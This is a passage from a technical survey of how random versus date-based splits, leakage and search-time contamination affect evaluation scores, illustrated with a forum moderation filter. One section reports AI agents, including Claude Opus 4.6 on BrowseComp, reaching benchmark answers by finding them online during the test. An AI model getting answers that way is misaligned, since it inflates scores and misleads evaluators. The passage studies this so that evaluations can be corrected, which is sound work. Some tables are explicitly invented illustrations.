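A base model may also have been trained on the kind of task in the test without having seen any of the test items or copies of them. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) call this "training on the test task" in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, and regard it as legitimate, or at least unavoidable. A developer might add questions and answers to the pretraining data or, as in *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025), choose documents that resemble a benchmark. Even the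 documents ranked highest by that method were only moderately similar to the benchmark questions, so a filter for copies would probably remove few of them.

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues compared 56 base models on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, and GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. They estimated the advantage of newer models with

$$A = \alpha \max(0, \log C - c_e) + \theta N + r + \varepsilon$$

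where $A$ is accuracy, $C$ is the amount of computation used in pretraining, $c_e$ is the point at which models start to beat guessing, $r$ is the accuracy of guessing and $\varepsilon$ is noise. $N$ is 1 for models trained after November 2023 and 0 for older ones, so $\theta$ is the advantage of newer models at equal computation. It came to 7 percentage points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K.

They then fine-tuned every model on the same task data, about 100,000 multiple-choice questions for MMLU and 600,000 math problems for GSM8K. The advantage fell to half a point on each test, too little to distinguish from zero. Fine-tuning only the older models recreated a gap of about the original size, and fine-tuning all of them closed it again.

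Memorised test items are an unlikely explanation. On two other benchmarks, ARC and HellaSwag, newer models had no clear advantage in the usual format, where the evaluator checks which answer the model rates as the most likely continuation. When the researchers rewrote the same items as multiple-choice questions, newer models had a large advantage. A date split would not have removed it, because practice with multiple choice also helps on new questions in that format.

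If the forum fine-tunes each candidate base model on the same 2024 messages, and has enough of them, it is already applying the remedy. Comparing its fine-tuned filter with an off-the-shelf model would be the right way to decide whether to fine-tune at all, but it would not be a fair test of the two base models.

*Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) describes a version for tasks with no separate training data. It trains each model on one example from the benchmark, then uses the remaining questions for both reinforcement learning and the final score. This made model rankings more consistent between GSM8K and another mathematics benchmark. Because the models adapt to the same questions that determine their scores, the method is better suited to comparing models than to estimating performance on future messages.

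### Finding the answer during the test

Search-time contamination, in which a model finds the answer on the web during the test, can happen whatever the date of its training data. *Search-Time Data Contamination* (Han, Mankikar and colleagues, 2025) found that, for about 3% of questions from three benchmarks, AI agents came across the answers on Hugging Face, a site where people publish datasets. Blocking the site lowered accuracy on those questions by about 15%, which changes the overall score by less than half a percentage point.

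Exposure can be far greater for older tests. In *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) examined six medical benchmarks, mainly with the agent Tongyi DeepResearch. They distinguished search results that only point to a benchmark, pages that contain the question, and pages that contain both the question and the answer. Only pages with the answer consistently helped. The agent opened such pages for nearly a quarter of the questions in MedMCQA, a set of Indian medical entrance questions that many websites reproduce, but for only 3 of 149 questions in the medical part of Humanity's Last Exam, a recent benchmark of very hard questions. Wang and colleagues estimated that scores were inflated by up to 4%.

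Many questions can be exposed with little effect on the score. Google's Gemini Deep Research visited pages containing both question and answer for 60 of 100 questions from MedQA, another of the six. But it scored 97% even without web search, compared with 99% with it. Anthropic found a similarly small effect when it corrected Claude Opus 4.6's result on BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts online. It had flagged 11 answers that the model reached in unintended ways. With the leaks blocked, the model still got 8 of them right, and its score fell from 86.81% to 86.57%.

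Search engines do a poor job of limiting results to pages from before the cut date, so date limits are an unreliable remedy. Paleka and colleagues note that pages change without getting a new date, and that old articles carry new sidebars and comments. The ranking of correctly dated results can also reveal later events. A search for "wuhan" restricted to pages from before December 2018 prominently returned the city's virology institute, which became famous during the pandemic.

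*BioStudyBench* uses stricter controls. Its agents have no general web search and can reach only approved sites. The search tools check the date of every record a second time, because databases sometimes list 1 January when the exact day is unknown. They also block the paper that contains the answer and remove links to later papers that cite it. Across 17,429 tool calls, none of the 8,071 records returned had a date after the cut-off.

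An ordinary text classifier can't search for anything, but if the forum's filter looked up links before judging a message, it might open a public page listing the posts that moderators had removed. In the test, such a page would reveal labels that didn't exist when the author sent the message. The engineers could avoid this by saving a copy of each linked page as soon as a message arrives and testing the filter on those copies.

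### When a test set expires

A date split is valid only for particular models. Suppose the forum publishes its 2025 messages with their labels in March 2026 so that others can check its result. The test remains sound for a base model whose data end in December 2024. But a developer who crawls the web in June 2026 may collect the messages and labels together. The test would then be unsafe for that developer's next model, because its training data would end after the messages were written.

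*BioStudyBench* will expire in this way once models have cut-offs later than September 2026, which is only three months after the latest cut-off among the models first tested on it. Keeping a test private slows this process. For shared tests, Wang and colleagues recommend that sites require registration to download the data and forbid redistribution.

The lasting solution is to collect new items. The procedure that produced *BioStudyBench* can produce another set from later papers, and the forum receives new messages every day. But scores from different sets aren't directly comparable. If last year's filter caught 80% of harmful messages from 2025 and this year's catches 78% of those from 2026, the new filter may be worse or the new messages may be harder.

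The forum can compare the two filters by keeping last year's and running it on the 2026 messages. If it catches 73% of them, the new filter is five percentage points better on the same test. Part of that lead may come from the new filter's more recent training data. To compare the methods alone, the engineers would also have to retrain last year's model on this year's training messages.

When old models are no longer available, item response theory offers a statistical link between tests. A common version gives model $i$ an ability $\theta_i$ and item $j$ a difficulty $b_j$, and sets the probability of a correct answer to

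$$P_{ij} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-a_j(\theta_i - b_j)}}$$

where $a_j$ measures how sharply the item separates strong models from weak ones. *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (2025) fitted models of this kind to the results of 102 language models and used them to evaluate others during pretraining, a different purpose from linking successive versions of a test. To link two versions, the evaluator needs some models that have taken both or some items that appear in both. Repeated items are risky once they are public. A newer model may have trained on them, and the calculation would then treat its familiarity with those items as greater ability.

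## How much the score changes when a random split is replaced

Suppose an early version of the forum's filter had an AUC of 0.90 on a random split, and the same kind of model scores 0.85 on a date split. Leakage in the random split may not explain the whole difference, because the date split also leaves less data for training. Say the forum has 100,000 labelled messages from each of two years and no validation set. A random split that sets aside a fifth of them leaves 160,000 for training, while the date split leaves only the 100,000 from 2024. A model trained on fewer messages usually scores lower, whatever their dates.

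### Separating training size from time

The engineers can allow for this with a size-matched control, which is a random split with the same training and test sizes as the date split. They shuffle the two years together, then draw 100,000 messages for training and 100,000 for the test. If $S$ is the score under each design, the total difference has two parts:

$$S_{\text{random}} - S_{\text{date}} = \underbrace{(S_{\text{random}} - S_{\text{matched}})}_{\text{training-size part}} + \underbrace{(S_{\text{matched}} - S_{\text{date}})}_{\text{time part}}$$

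If the control scores 0.88, training size accounts for 0.02 of the difference and time for 0.03. The messages can be divided at a given date in only one way but shuffled in many, so the engineers should average the control's score over several shuffles.

Correcting for differences in split size can change the result substantially. *Temporal Leakage in Financial News NLP* (2026) compares date splits with size-matched random splits for models that make predictions from financial news. It uses the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which is 0 for guessing and 1 for perfect predictions. A fine-tuned version of FinBERT, a language model for financial text, scored 2.72 times as high on the random split as on the date split when the sizes differed, and 1.75 times as high when they were equal.

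The separation isn't perfect. In a shuffled dataset, a larger training set also contains more messages from the same arguments as the test messages, so some of the effect of leakage can be attributed to training-set size.

### Holding the test messages fixed

The time part still has several causes. In the size-matched control, the model trains on messages from the same threads as the test messages, which is leakage, and it also learns the slang and topics of 2025. The date split removes most of the leakage and all of the training on 2025 messages, so it tests the model under real distribution shift. The control's test messages come from both years, while the date split's come only from 2025, so any extra difficulty in the later messages also counts towards the time part.

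The 2025 messages could also be easier. *TabReD* gives an example from loan defaults, where the model's error fell over time even though the data were shifting. Later outcomes can contain less random variation, which makes them easier to predict. A model trained on data from the later period would have done even better, so the shift still hurt the original model. The time part can therefore be zero even when the data have changed.

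To separate these causes, the engineers can set aside a random half of the 2025 messages as a shared test set for three models, each trained on 50,000 messages. In the table, "related" messages are 2025 messages that share a thread with a test message or nearly copy one. The scores are invented.

| Training messages | AUC on the fixed test |
|---|---|
| 2024 only | 0.85 |
| 2024 and 2025, without related messages | 0.86 |
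| 2024 and 2025, with related messages | 0.88 |

All three rows use the same test set and training size, so related messages add 0.02 to the score and general exposure to 2025 data adds 0.01. The first figure estimates the leakage, and the second estimates how much the shift lowers the score. Both are approximate, because any semantic duplicates the engineers missed would count towards the shift. The second model also trains on messages written after some of the test messages, which may give it information about later events.

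*Protocol before progress* (2026) applies this approach to forecasting ship movements. When it splits short stretches of ship tracks at random, 97% to 98% of the test vessels also appear in training, and test stretches overlap training stretches from the same voyage. To measure the effect of shared vessels, the paper keeps the test set and training size fixed and varies only whether the training data include other stretches from the test vessels. It measures shift separately. For example, it tests on fishing boats after training without any, then repeats the test with an equally large training set that includes some.

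Few studies measure the effects of both leakage and change over time. *BoviShift* (2026), a six-year study of cattle images, points out that research on each has lacked data for measuring the two effects together with the same models.

### How large the time part usually is

Roth made the broadest measurement of the part of the change due to time, searching 1,853 public datasets for columns that record time. For each dataset that had one, Roth put the rows in time order, trained a model on the earliest rows, tested it on the next block, then added that block to the training data and repeated the process. The first models train on very little data, so Roth ran a control with the same sequence of training and test sizes on shuffled rows.

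| Datasets | Number | Average time part (AUC) | Share above zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine timestamps | 14 | +0.023 | 57% |
| Currency prices | 92 | −0.006 | 42% |
| Misleading time columns | 23 | +0.002 | – |

The currency datasets are a fairly weak check on the method. Roth expected no effect there, reasoning that an efficient market leaves no pattern over time for a model to exploit, and the average effect was indeed close to zero. But a model that can't predict prices at all will score about 0.5 however anyone splits the data. The columns in the third group, such as hours worked per week, record durations, although their names suggest dates. Sorting by them made almost no difference, so putting rows in order doesn't by itself create a gap.

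The average of 0.023 describes few of the 14 datasets well. Only eight had a positive time part. If each dataset were equally likely to be positive or negative, eight or more would be positive about 40% of the time. A few larger effects account for much of the average, including 0.03 each for an electricity market and a directory of drugs.

The largest effect was in credit-card fraud, and it depended heavily on the amount of data. Roth found a difference of 0.12 on a subsample of 20,000 payments but only 0.013 on the full 284,000 after controlling for size. Fraud is rare, so the subsample probably contains few fraudulent payments, and a handful of payments could change the AUC substantially. If the average of 0.023 includes the subsample figure, using the full-data figure instead would lower the average to about 0.015.

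Choosing the best of ten configurations by test score had a larger and more consistent effect, raising AUC by 0.040 on average and in 92% of 2,047 datasets. Some of this gain is real improvement, because Roth compared the chosen configuration with one picked at random, and the chosen one is often better. Assuming that models trained from different random seeds are equally good, Roth estimates that luck accounts for about 90% of the gain at around 2,000 rows but 10% at 10,000 rows. At 10,000 rows, the part due to luck would be about 0.004, which is less than the part due to time in the full fraud data. Keeping the test set out of model selection therefore probably matters more than the choice of split for a small dataset, though the split may matter more for a large one that changes over time.

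Roth also warns that 0.023 is not an upper limit. The experiments could not detect inputs that already contain later information, such as a rolling average that includes future records, and these can inflate scores much more.

### Differences between test days

Liu (2026), in *How Much Fresh Data Should CTR Recalibration Use?*, trained models to predict whether people would click on advertisements. The Avazu dataset records 40.4 million ad displays over ten days in October 2014. The first date split used 21 to 25 October for training and each of the next four days for testing. The second shifted the training and test periods one day later. The random split pooled all ten days.

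For logistic regression, the simplest of the three models, the random split gave an AUC of 0.7455 and a calibration error of 0.0051. The date splits gave the following results.

| Test day | AUC, trained 21–25 Oct | AUC, trained 22–26 Oct | Calibration error, trained 21–25 Oct | Calibration error, trained 22–26 Oct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sunday 26 | 0.7320* | – | 0.0092* | – |
| Monday 27 | 0.7384 | 0.7457* | 0.0118 | 0.0097* |
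| Tuesday 28 | 0.7497 | 0.7517 | 0.0084 | 0.0101 |
| Wednesday 29 | 0.7352 | 0.7368 | 0.0054 | 0.0072 |
| Thursday 30 | – | 0.7277 | – | 0.0108 |

The asterisks mark tests that left out the first six hours of the day.

On the first day after training, the total difference in AUC is

$$0.7455 - 0.7320 = 0.0135$$

The two neural networks in the study, DeepFM and DCN-v2, show almost the same gap, at 0.0139 and 0.0141. Part of the gap may come from training size, because the random split has 4.00 million training displays and the first date split has 3.34 million. The second date split has 3.95 million, nearly as many as the random split, and on its first test day the gap is almost zero (−0.0002).

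Training size probably accounts for only a small part of the 0.0135 gap. The second date split's first test day was a Monday instead of a Sunday, so Tuesday and Wednesday allow a better comparison. On those days, both versions of the model were tested on exactly the same displays. The later version had 18% more training data, which was also a day fresher, but its AUC was only 0.0020 higher on Tuesday and 0.0016 higher on Wednesday.

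Most of the rest may be due to the particular day. The first version's AUC ranges from 0.7320 on Sunday to 0.7497 on Tuesday with no change in the model or its training data. Tuesday's AUC is 0.0042 higher than the random split's, so someone who tested only on that day would conclude that the random split had given too low a score. Liu notes that comparing the two designs on the same target day would isolate the effect of the split. For Sunday, this would mean training one model on earlier days and another on an equally large random sample that includes other displays from that Sunday.

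The mix of labels also distorts one of the study's measures. Log loss penalises a model for giving a low probability to what happened, and lower is better. For logistic regression it was 0.3988 on the random split and 0.4193 on Sunday, about 5% higher. But people clicked on 18.1% of Sunday's advertisements, compared with 17.0% overall, and outcomes are harder to predict the closer they are to an even split. Liu therefore divided each log loss by that of a forecast that always gives the average click rate, which reduced the difference to 1.5%.

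AUC can also miss an important kind of error, because a filter that doubled all its probabilities would still rank the messages in the same order. Calibration is the agreement between predicted probabilities and actual frequencies. If a model gives 1,000 advertisements a 20% chance of a click and people click on 170 of them, its predictions for that group are off by three percentage points. Liu sorted predictions into 15 bins by probability and averaged these differences:

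$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{b=1}^{15} \frac{n_b}{n}\,\left|\bar{p}_b - \bar{y}_b\right|$$

Here $n_b$ is the number of the $n$ predictions that fall in bin $b$, $\bar{p}_b$ is their average probability and $\bar{y}_b$ is the share of clicks in the bin. The calibration error in the table is the expected calibration error (ECE).

For logistic regression, the calibration error on the random split was 55% of the error on Sunday. It was 52% of the error on the first day of the second date split, even though the gap in AUC had disappeared there. A forum that hides every message with a probability above 0.8 relies on calibration, so it can't assume that this threshold will keep working just because AUC is steady.

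Such a result is more reliable for some models than for others. Liu repeated the training with three random seeds, which set the model's starting point and the order of the data. For logistic regression, the random split's calibration error was between 55% and 62% of Sunday's. For DeepFM it ranged from 55% to 89%, and for DCN-v2 from 58% to 104%. With a single run, a developer could have reported either a large calibration gap for DCN-v2 or none. The direction of the difference was much more consistent. Depending on the seed, the random split had the lower error in 20 to 23 of the 24 combinations of model, date split and test day.

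The choice of cut date can matter as much. *Interpretable Cyber-Physical Attack Detection in Smart Grids* (2026) reports an F1 of 0.80 on a single date split with three quarters of the data in training, but an average of 0.88, with a spread of 0.06, across eight cut dates. The single split alone would have exaggerated the drop in score, partly because scores tended to fall at later cut dates. Each test block had only about 230 records, so some of the spread is probably chance.

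### Records that share an origin

Sometimes most of the inflation comes from splitting groups of records with nearly the same outcome between training and test. Gurov (2026), in *Mismeasuring the Life of a Line of Code*, predicted how soon programmers would remove a line of code, using 32.5 million lines from 120 software projects. An early model had an AUC of 0.92, which Gurov did not believe. The split kept each file entirely in training or test, but programmers often add lines to several files in a single commit, so lines from the same commit ended up in both.

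Gurov then kept the same model and changed only how the lines were divided. The measure is concordance, the share of pairs of lines whose order of removal the model predicts correctly. It has the same scale as AUC but also accounts for when lines were removed.

| How the lines are divided | Concordance |
|---|---|
| By file | 0.83 |
| By the event that removed them | 0.77 |
| By the commit that added them | about 0.75 |
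| By date | 0.72 |

The first three rows are random splits of lines written in the same half-year. The last row is a split with older lines for training and lines from that half-year for testing.

All the inputs describe a line when a programmer added it, so they contain no later information, and the leak comes through the labels. Of the lines from one commit that programmers later delete, two thirds are deleted together in a single commit. If half of such a group is in the training set, the model can learn what happens to the other half. It would never have this help in use, because nobody knows yet what will happen to any line in a new commit.

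Splitting by commit lowers concordance by about 0.08, most of the total difference of 0.11. Splitting by removal event lowers it by 0.06. These two effects can't be added because they overlap: lines added together are often removed together. The remaining 0.03 between the commit split and the date split may understate the effect of time, because Gurov did not match training sizes here. The model in the date split could train on all the earlier lines, probably many more than half of the lines from one half-year.

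The score of 0.72 is also the best from five cut dates. The worst was 0.55, barely better than guessing, and the result depended on which projects were clearing out code at the time. Scores for predicting small edits to a line varied less, from 0.70 to 0.76 across the same dates, and splitting by file inflated them by only about 0.06.

For the forum, a thread is the nearest equivalent to a commit, because moderators may delete a whole argument at once. The engineers can add a random split by thread as a step between the ordinary random split and the date split. If most of the drop in score occurs between the ordinary random split and the thread split, shared threads are the main problem. The engineers can then compare other random splits fairly by keeping threads whole, but they will still need a date split to estimate future performance.

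### Changes in the ranking of models

Several studies suggest that a random split often inflates one model's score more than another's, which can mislead someone who only wants to pick the better of the two. Inflation would do little harm to that comparison if it were the same for both models.

*TabReD* compares four kinds of model on three date splits and three random splits, with the same training, validation and test sizes, and averages the results over 15 training runs. XGBoost, the tree-based method, lost some of its lead over neural networks on six of the eight datasets when the test data came later than the training data. *TabReD* suggests that tree-based models may be less robust to shift, or may benefit more from leakage in a random split. Training size can't explain the change because it was the same in both kinds of split, but the use of late validation sets, which Cai and Ye challenged,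 might explain it.

The scores in *TabReD* also varied more on the date splits than on the random ones. Because the difference between models shrinks on date splits as well, a developer needs more training runs and more cut dates to tell two models apart.

*From Leakage to Fidelity* (Peng, Wang and colleagues, 2027) reports a larger reordering among models that predict how widely something will spread. One of its datasets, APS, tracks citations of physics papers. The models are scored on error, the mean squared difference between the logarithms of the predicted and actual counts, so lower scores are better.

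| Model | Error, random split | Error, date split | Rank, random split | Rank, date split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CasFlow | 1.06 | 2.66 | 1 | 5 |
| CasTemp | 1.07 | 1.92 | 2 | 1 |
| CasCN | 1.19 | 2.50 | 3 | 3 |
| CTCP | 1.36 | 2.80 | 4 | 6 |
| DeepHawkes | 1.43 | 2.52 | 5 | 4 |
| VNOIP | 1.74 | 2.40 | 6 | 2 |
| CasDo | 2.08 | 4.84 | 7 | 7 |

CasFlow falls from first place to fifth, and VNOIP rises from sixth to second. The rank correlation between the two rankings is only 0.32. CasTemp, the researchers' own method, now ranks first, but its score was already within 0.01 of the top score on the random split.

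Peng and colleagues describe the rise in error as inflation caused by the random split. That is hard to establish from these numbers, because the models predict different things in the two designs. In the random split, time is measured from each paper's publication, and the model uses the paper's early citations to predict how many more will follow within a set time. In the date split, the model uses citations from one five-year calendar period to predict the number in the next, whatever the paper's age. The error may be higher simply because the second task is harder.

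The overlap between training and test data doesn't fit a simple leakage explanation either. On APS, the overlap in users (those who pass an item on) was 7.2% in the random split and 17.5% in the date split. Every item in the date split's test set also appeared in its training data, in an earlier period. On a Twitter dataset, six of the seven models had a lower error on the date split than on the random split, including CasFlow, whose error fell from 1.30 to 1.24.

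The ranking from the date split is still more useful to someone who needs calendar forecasts, because it comes from the task they face. But CasFlow's fall from first place doesn't prove that leakage had put it there. Testing that would require keeping the same prediction task and test items and changing only the training data.

### Effects on different scales

The table below compares the main results. Each arrow points from the random-split score to the date-split score.

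| Source and data | Random design | Metric | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roth, 14 datasets with timestamps | Size-matched | AUC, higher is better | 0.023 lower by date on average |
| Roth, 92 currency datasets | Size-matched | AUC, higher is better | 0.006 higher by date on average |
| Liu, logistic regression, Sunday | 20% more training data | AUC, higher is better | 0.7455 → 0.7320 |
| Liu, logistic regression, Sunday | 20% more training data | Calibration error, lower is better | 0.0051 → 0.0092 |
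| Gurov, removal of code | Split by file, sizes not matched | Concordance, higher is better | 0.83 → 0.72 |
| Gurov, removal of code | Split by commit, sizes not matched | Concordance, higher is better | about 0.75 → 0.72 |
| *Temporal Leakage in Financial News NLP*, fine-tuned FinBERT | Size-matched | MCC, higher is better | 1.75 times as high on the random split |
| Peng and colleagues, CasFlow on APS | Different prediction windows | Squared log error, lower is better | 1.06 → 2.66 |
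| Peng and colleagues, CasFlow on Twitter | Different prediction windows | Squared log error, lower is better | 1.30 → 1.24 |

Averaging these effects into a standard deduction for random splits would be a mistake, because the metrics have different units and converting them to percentages doesn't make them comparable. On the Sunday test, Liu's logistic regression loses 1.8% of its AUC while its calibration error rises by 80%, although both figures describe the same predictions. The percentage loss in AUC also depends on where the scale starts, and is 5.5% when measured from 0.5, the score for guessing.

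The ratio of the random-split score to the date-split score is least reliable when the date-split score is close to zero. In *Temporal Leakage in Financial News NLP*, one model's MCC was only about 0.03 higher on the random split than on the date split, but the ratio was 28.9 because the date-split MCC was 0.001.

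## How fine-tuned models perform as the test data gets later

A date split gives the forum one score for all of 2025, which doesn't show whether the filter got steadily worse during the year or how soon it will need retraining. To find out, the engineers can train a series of filters, each on all the messages up to a later date than the one before, and test every filter on every period.

### Reading a period-by-period table

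The table below shows what they might find. The scores are invented AUCs, and each row is a different filter.

| Trained up to the end of | Jan–Jun 2024 | Jul–Dec 2024 | Jan–Jun 2025 | Jul–Dec 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2024 | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.83 |
| December 2024 | 0.88 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.86 |
| June 2025 | 0.88 | 0.89 | 0.86 | 0.88 |
| December 2025 | 0.87 | 0.89 | 0.87 | 0.91 |

Holzinger and Colletti use this kind of grid. The in-distribution scores are on the diagonal, from 0.88 at the top left to 0.91 at the bottom right, and the scores on later periods are to the right of it.

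Along the first row, the oldest filter falls from 0.88 to 0.80 and then rises to 0.83. The filter itself did not change, so the recovery must come from the messages. The column for January to June 2025 suggests that those messages were harder to judge, because even a filter trained up to June 2025 scores only 0.86 on them. If $M_{ij}$ is the score of filter $i$ on period $j$, the oldest filter's fall has two parts:

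$$\underbrace{M_{11}-M_{13}}_{0.08}=\underbrace{(M_{11}-M_{33})}_{0.02}+\underbrace{(M_{33}-M_{13})}_{0.06}$$

The 0.02 is roughly the difference in difficulty between the two periods. The oldest filter scores 0.06 lower because it didn't train on newer messages. Some of that gap may come from the amount of training data, since the newer filter trained on three half-years of messages and the older one on only one. The engineers can rule this out by training every filter on the same number of messages, as in the size-matched control.

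### Which in-distribution score to compare with

*WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2021) is an early account of this problem. It collects ten datasets for studying realistic distribution shifts. Most of them test models on data from new hospitals, cameras or users, but the same reasoning applies to new dates.

In one of Koh and colleagues' tasks, models trained on photographs of wheat fields in Europe had to find the heads of wheat in photographs of fields in North America. Wheat grows more densely in some regions than in others, and densely packed heads are harder to detect, whichever fields a model trained on.

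They describe five ways to obtain a reference score. The table shows each one applied to the forum's date split, where the out-of-distribution score comes from training on 2024 data and testing on 2025 data.

| Reference | Training data | Test data | Weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Train-to-train | 2024 | Held-out 2024 | Counts harder test messages as a loss due to time |
| Test-to-test | 2025 | Other 2025 messages | Needs as many labelled messages from 2025 as from 2024 |
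| Mixed-to-test | Both years | Held-out 2025 | One model has to fit both years, which may lower the reference |
| Random split | Both years, shuffled | Both years, shuffled | Changes the test messages |
| Average | 2024 | All groups together, compared with the worst group | Measures differences between groups and also changes the test messages |

Test-to-test is the cleanest comparison, but Koh and colleagues had too little data from the test distributions to use it for any of their ten datasets. They used mixed-to-test for four of them. One was a set of satellite images in which the test images were taken later than the training images and came from regions of unequal difficulty. Accuracy in the worst region was 48.6% for a model trained on images from both periods and 32.3% for one trained only on the earlier images.

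Whether a model appears to improve or decline on later data can depend on what its score is compared with. In a side experiment, Koh and colleagues fine-tuned BERT, a language model, to predict star ratings using Yelp reviews of restaurants and other businesses from 2006 to 2013. Its accuracy was 71.4% on the training reviews and 76.0% on reviews from 2014 to 2019, which were easier. The rise hid a small loss relative to a model trained on reviews from the later years, which was more accurate on them by about three percentage points in 2018, when the gap was largest.

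### Wild-Time and its fixed cut date

Yao, Choi and colleagues (2022), in *Wild-Time*, brought together five datasets that change over time, with six tasks. Their main protocol uses one cut date for each dataset. They trained on the earlier periods, held back a tenth or a fifth of each for the in-distribution score, and tested on all the later periods. If $R_t$ is the score in period $t$ and $\mathcal{T}$ is the set of later periods, they report

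$$\text{Avg} = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{T}|}\sum_{t\in\mathcal{T}} R_t, \qquad \text{Worst} = \min_{t\in\mathcal{T}} R_t$$

A model can score much lower in its worst period than it does on average. On school portraits taken after 1970, a model trained on older portraits averaged 79.5% but fell to 63.1% in its worst year. A second protocol moves the cut date forward one period at a time and tests on the next few periods, as a developer who retrains regularly might.

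The table shows the results of ordinary training. For the last column, Yao and colleagues trained on data from all periods and tested on the later ones, to check whether later items were simply harder.

| Task | Measure | Earlier periods | Later periods | Later periods, after training on all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender from a school portrait | Accuracy, % | 98.0 | 79.5 | 94.6 |
| Land use from a satellite image | Accuracy, % | 58.1 | 54.1 | 57.8 |
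| Return to hospital within 15 days | Accuracy, % | 73.0 | 61.3 | 57.2 |
| Death in hospital | AUC × 100 | 90.9 | 72.9 | 91.0 |
| Topic of a news headline | Accuracy, % | 79.4 | 70.4 | 78.1 |
| Field of a research paper from its title | Accuracy, % | 53.8 | 45.9 | 52.1 |

The abstract gives an average drop of 20%. The six drops in this table average 11.5 points, or about 15% of the earlier score.

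On five tasks, training on all periods recovered most or all of the loss, so the later items can't have been much harder. The exception was returns to hospital, where the model trained on all periods did worse on later patients than the model trained only on earlier ones. This comparison gives no reason to blame the fall from 73.0% to 61.3% on missing later data, and harder cases explain it at least as well.

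The check may also inflate scores on the other five tasks. Yao and colleagues describe the later test set as containing every item from the later periods, including those set aside for training. If they merged those training items into the mixed set, the model trained on most of its test items.

Yao and colleagues also used Wild-Time to compare 13 approaches, including ordinary training and methods meant to make models more robust. None was consistently better than ordinary training, and many methods helped on one task but hurt on another. Training on the periods in order, with the newest last, raised accuracy on paper titles from 45.9% to 50.3% but lowered it on satellite images from 54.1% to 44.3%. CORAL, which pushes a model to represent different periods alike, raised the AUC for deaths in hospital from 0.729 to 0.780 but lowered accuracy on paper titles to 42.3%. The models were small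 by today's standards, so these results are weak evidence of how current methods would do.

### The models that lose most can still be best

In July 2026, Holzinger and Colletti built the full period-by-period table for many more models. They used school portraits from 1905 to 2013, Amazon reviews from 2014 to 2023, and research papers from 2000 to 2025. For each period, they trained a new model on 70% of the items from that period and all earlier periods and kept the other 30% for in-distribution tests. They repeated each series with three or five random seeds.

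A table's decay, its summary measure, is the average of the diagonal minus the average of all the later scores. The portraits gave these results for four of the 21 models.

| Model | Same period | Later periods | Decay | Share of lead over guessing lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large convolutional network | 92.7% | 79.0% | 13.7 points | 32% |
| ConvNeXt-S, pretrained | 79.8% | 70.6% | 9.2 points | 31% |
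| DINOv3-S, pretrained | 65.8% | 57.9% | 7.9 points | 50% |
| Small multilayer perceptron | 69.4% | 62.3% | 7.1 points | 37% |

A convolutional network detects local patterns anywhere in an image, while a multilayer perceptron has no built-in information about which pixels are neighbours. For the two pretrained models, Holzinger and Colletti froze all existing parameters and trained only a final layer.

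They conclude that the features that make a model accurate within a period are often the first to go out of date. The large convolutional network loses the most points and the small perceptron the fewest, but the perceptron starts with a smaller lead over guessing, which scores about 50% on this task. It loses a larger share of that lead than the convolutional network does (a calculation added in the last column). The convolutional network also has the highest later score of all 21 models, so a forum that picked the model with the smallest decay would get a steadier filter that made more mistakes than the convolutional network.

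The reviews show a similar pattern. Holzinger and Colletti measured squared error, averaged so that each star rating counted equally. One recurrent network, which reads a review word by word, had an error of about 0.68 on reviews from its training period and 0.80 on later ones. The error of DeBERTa-v3, a pretrained model, rose less, from 0.81 to 0.85, but was higher in both periods. On the research papers, the models trained for the task all scored an AUC of about 0.97 or 0.98 and lost around 0.03 on later data.

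### Averages across cut dates

The average decay on the portraits hides large differences between cut dates. These are the averages for the convolutional networks:

| Trained up to | Later score | Decay |
|---|---|---|
| 1944 | 80.3% | 16.7 points |
| 1978 | 87.1% | −5.3 points |
| 2012 | 96.4% | −6.4 points |

A negative decay means that a model scored higher on later portraits than on held-out portraits from the cut-off year. The average decay was negative in every family of models for the 1978 and 2012 cut-offs. Presumably late-1970s fashions made boys and girls harder to tell apart. The 2012 row has only one later year to test on, so it shows little about ageing.

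Holzinger and Colletti try to separate the passage of time from the difficulty of a particular year with a forgetting curve. It averages all the scores with the same distance $\ell$ between the last training period and the test period:

$$F(\ell) = \operatorname{mean}_i\, M_{i,\,i+\ell}$$

Averaging scores across models at each time gap evens out unusual years when the gap is short, but only the models trained on the earliest data cover the long gaps. With portraits up to 2013, only a model trained on portraits from 1933 or earlier can be tested 80 years ahead, and that model had few portraits to learn from. The end of the curve therefore reflects both the time gap and small training sets. The overall decay has the same problem to a lesser degree, because early models can be tested on more later periods and so contribute more scores to the average.

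Another weakness of the text results is that the models trained for the task all use word representations from RoBERTa, a language model released in 2019. A model "trained up to 2010" on research papers has therefore benefited from text written years later. Holzinger and Colletti suggest that RoBERTa's earlier exposure to the vocabulary explains why the losses on papers are so small. Building the forum's June 2024 row from a base model with a 2026 cut-off would be the equivalent mistake.

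### Released language models on new questions and new text

In *Is Your LLM Outdated?*, Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested models as released, without fine-tuning them for a task. One part of their benchmark, Freshbench, consists of multiple-choice questions about future events, taken from a forecasting site. They used each model's release date as the cut date and reported accuracy in two-month periods.

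A November 2023 version of GPT-4 answered 66% of questions correctly in the period before release. In the next five periods it scored 45%, 39%, 36%, 47% and 43%. Most of the drop came in the first of these, and the scores then fluctuated. Each period has different questions, so easier ones could produce a recovery and harder ones could exaggerate a decline. Llama 2 7B, a much smaller model, started at 27% and stayed between 18% and 33%. Zhu and colleagues note that stronger models decline faster, but they also have more room to decline, as the convolutional networks did.

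The other part of Freshbench measures how well a model predicts new text:

$$\text{bits per character} = \frac{-\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log_2 p(w_i \mid w_1,\dots,w_{i-1})}{\text{number of characters}}$$

Here $w_i$ is the $i$-th piece of the text and $p$ is the probability the model assigned to it. Lower scores are better. Dividing by the number of characters allows a fair comparison of models that break text into pieces of different lengths.

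Scores on BBC news gradually worsened over time, while scores on new Wikipedia articles stayed almost level. The difference comes from their content. Zhu and colleagues had GPT-4o classify about 500 samples and found that 98% of the Wikipedia text was about historical matters, while 92% of the BBC text was about recent events. A recently dated article on the history of India can contain no new information, so a forum that imported an encyclopedia's latest pages as "new" data would measure very little change.

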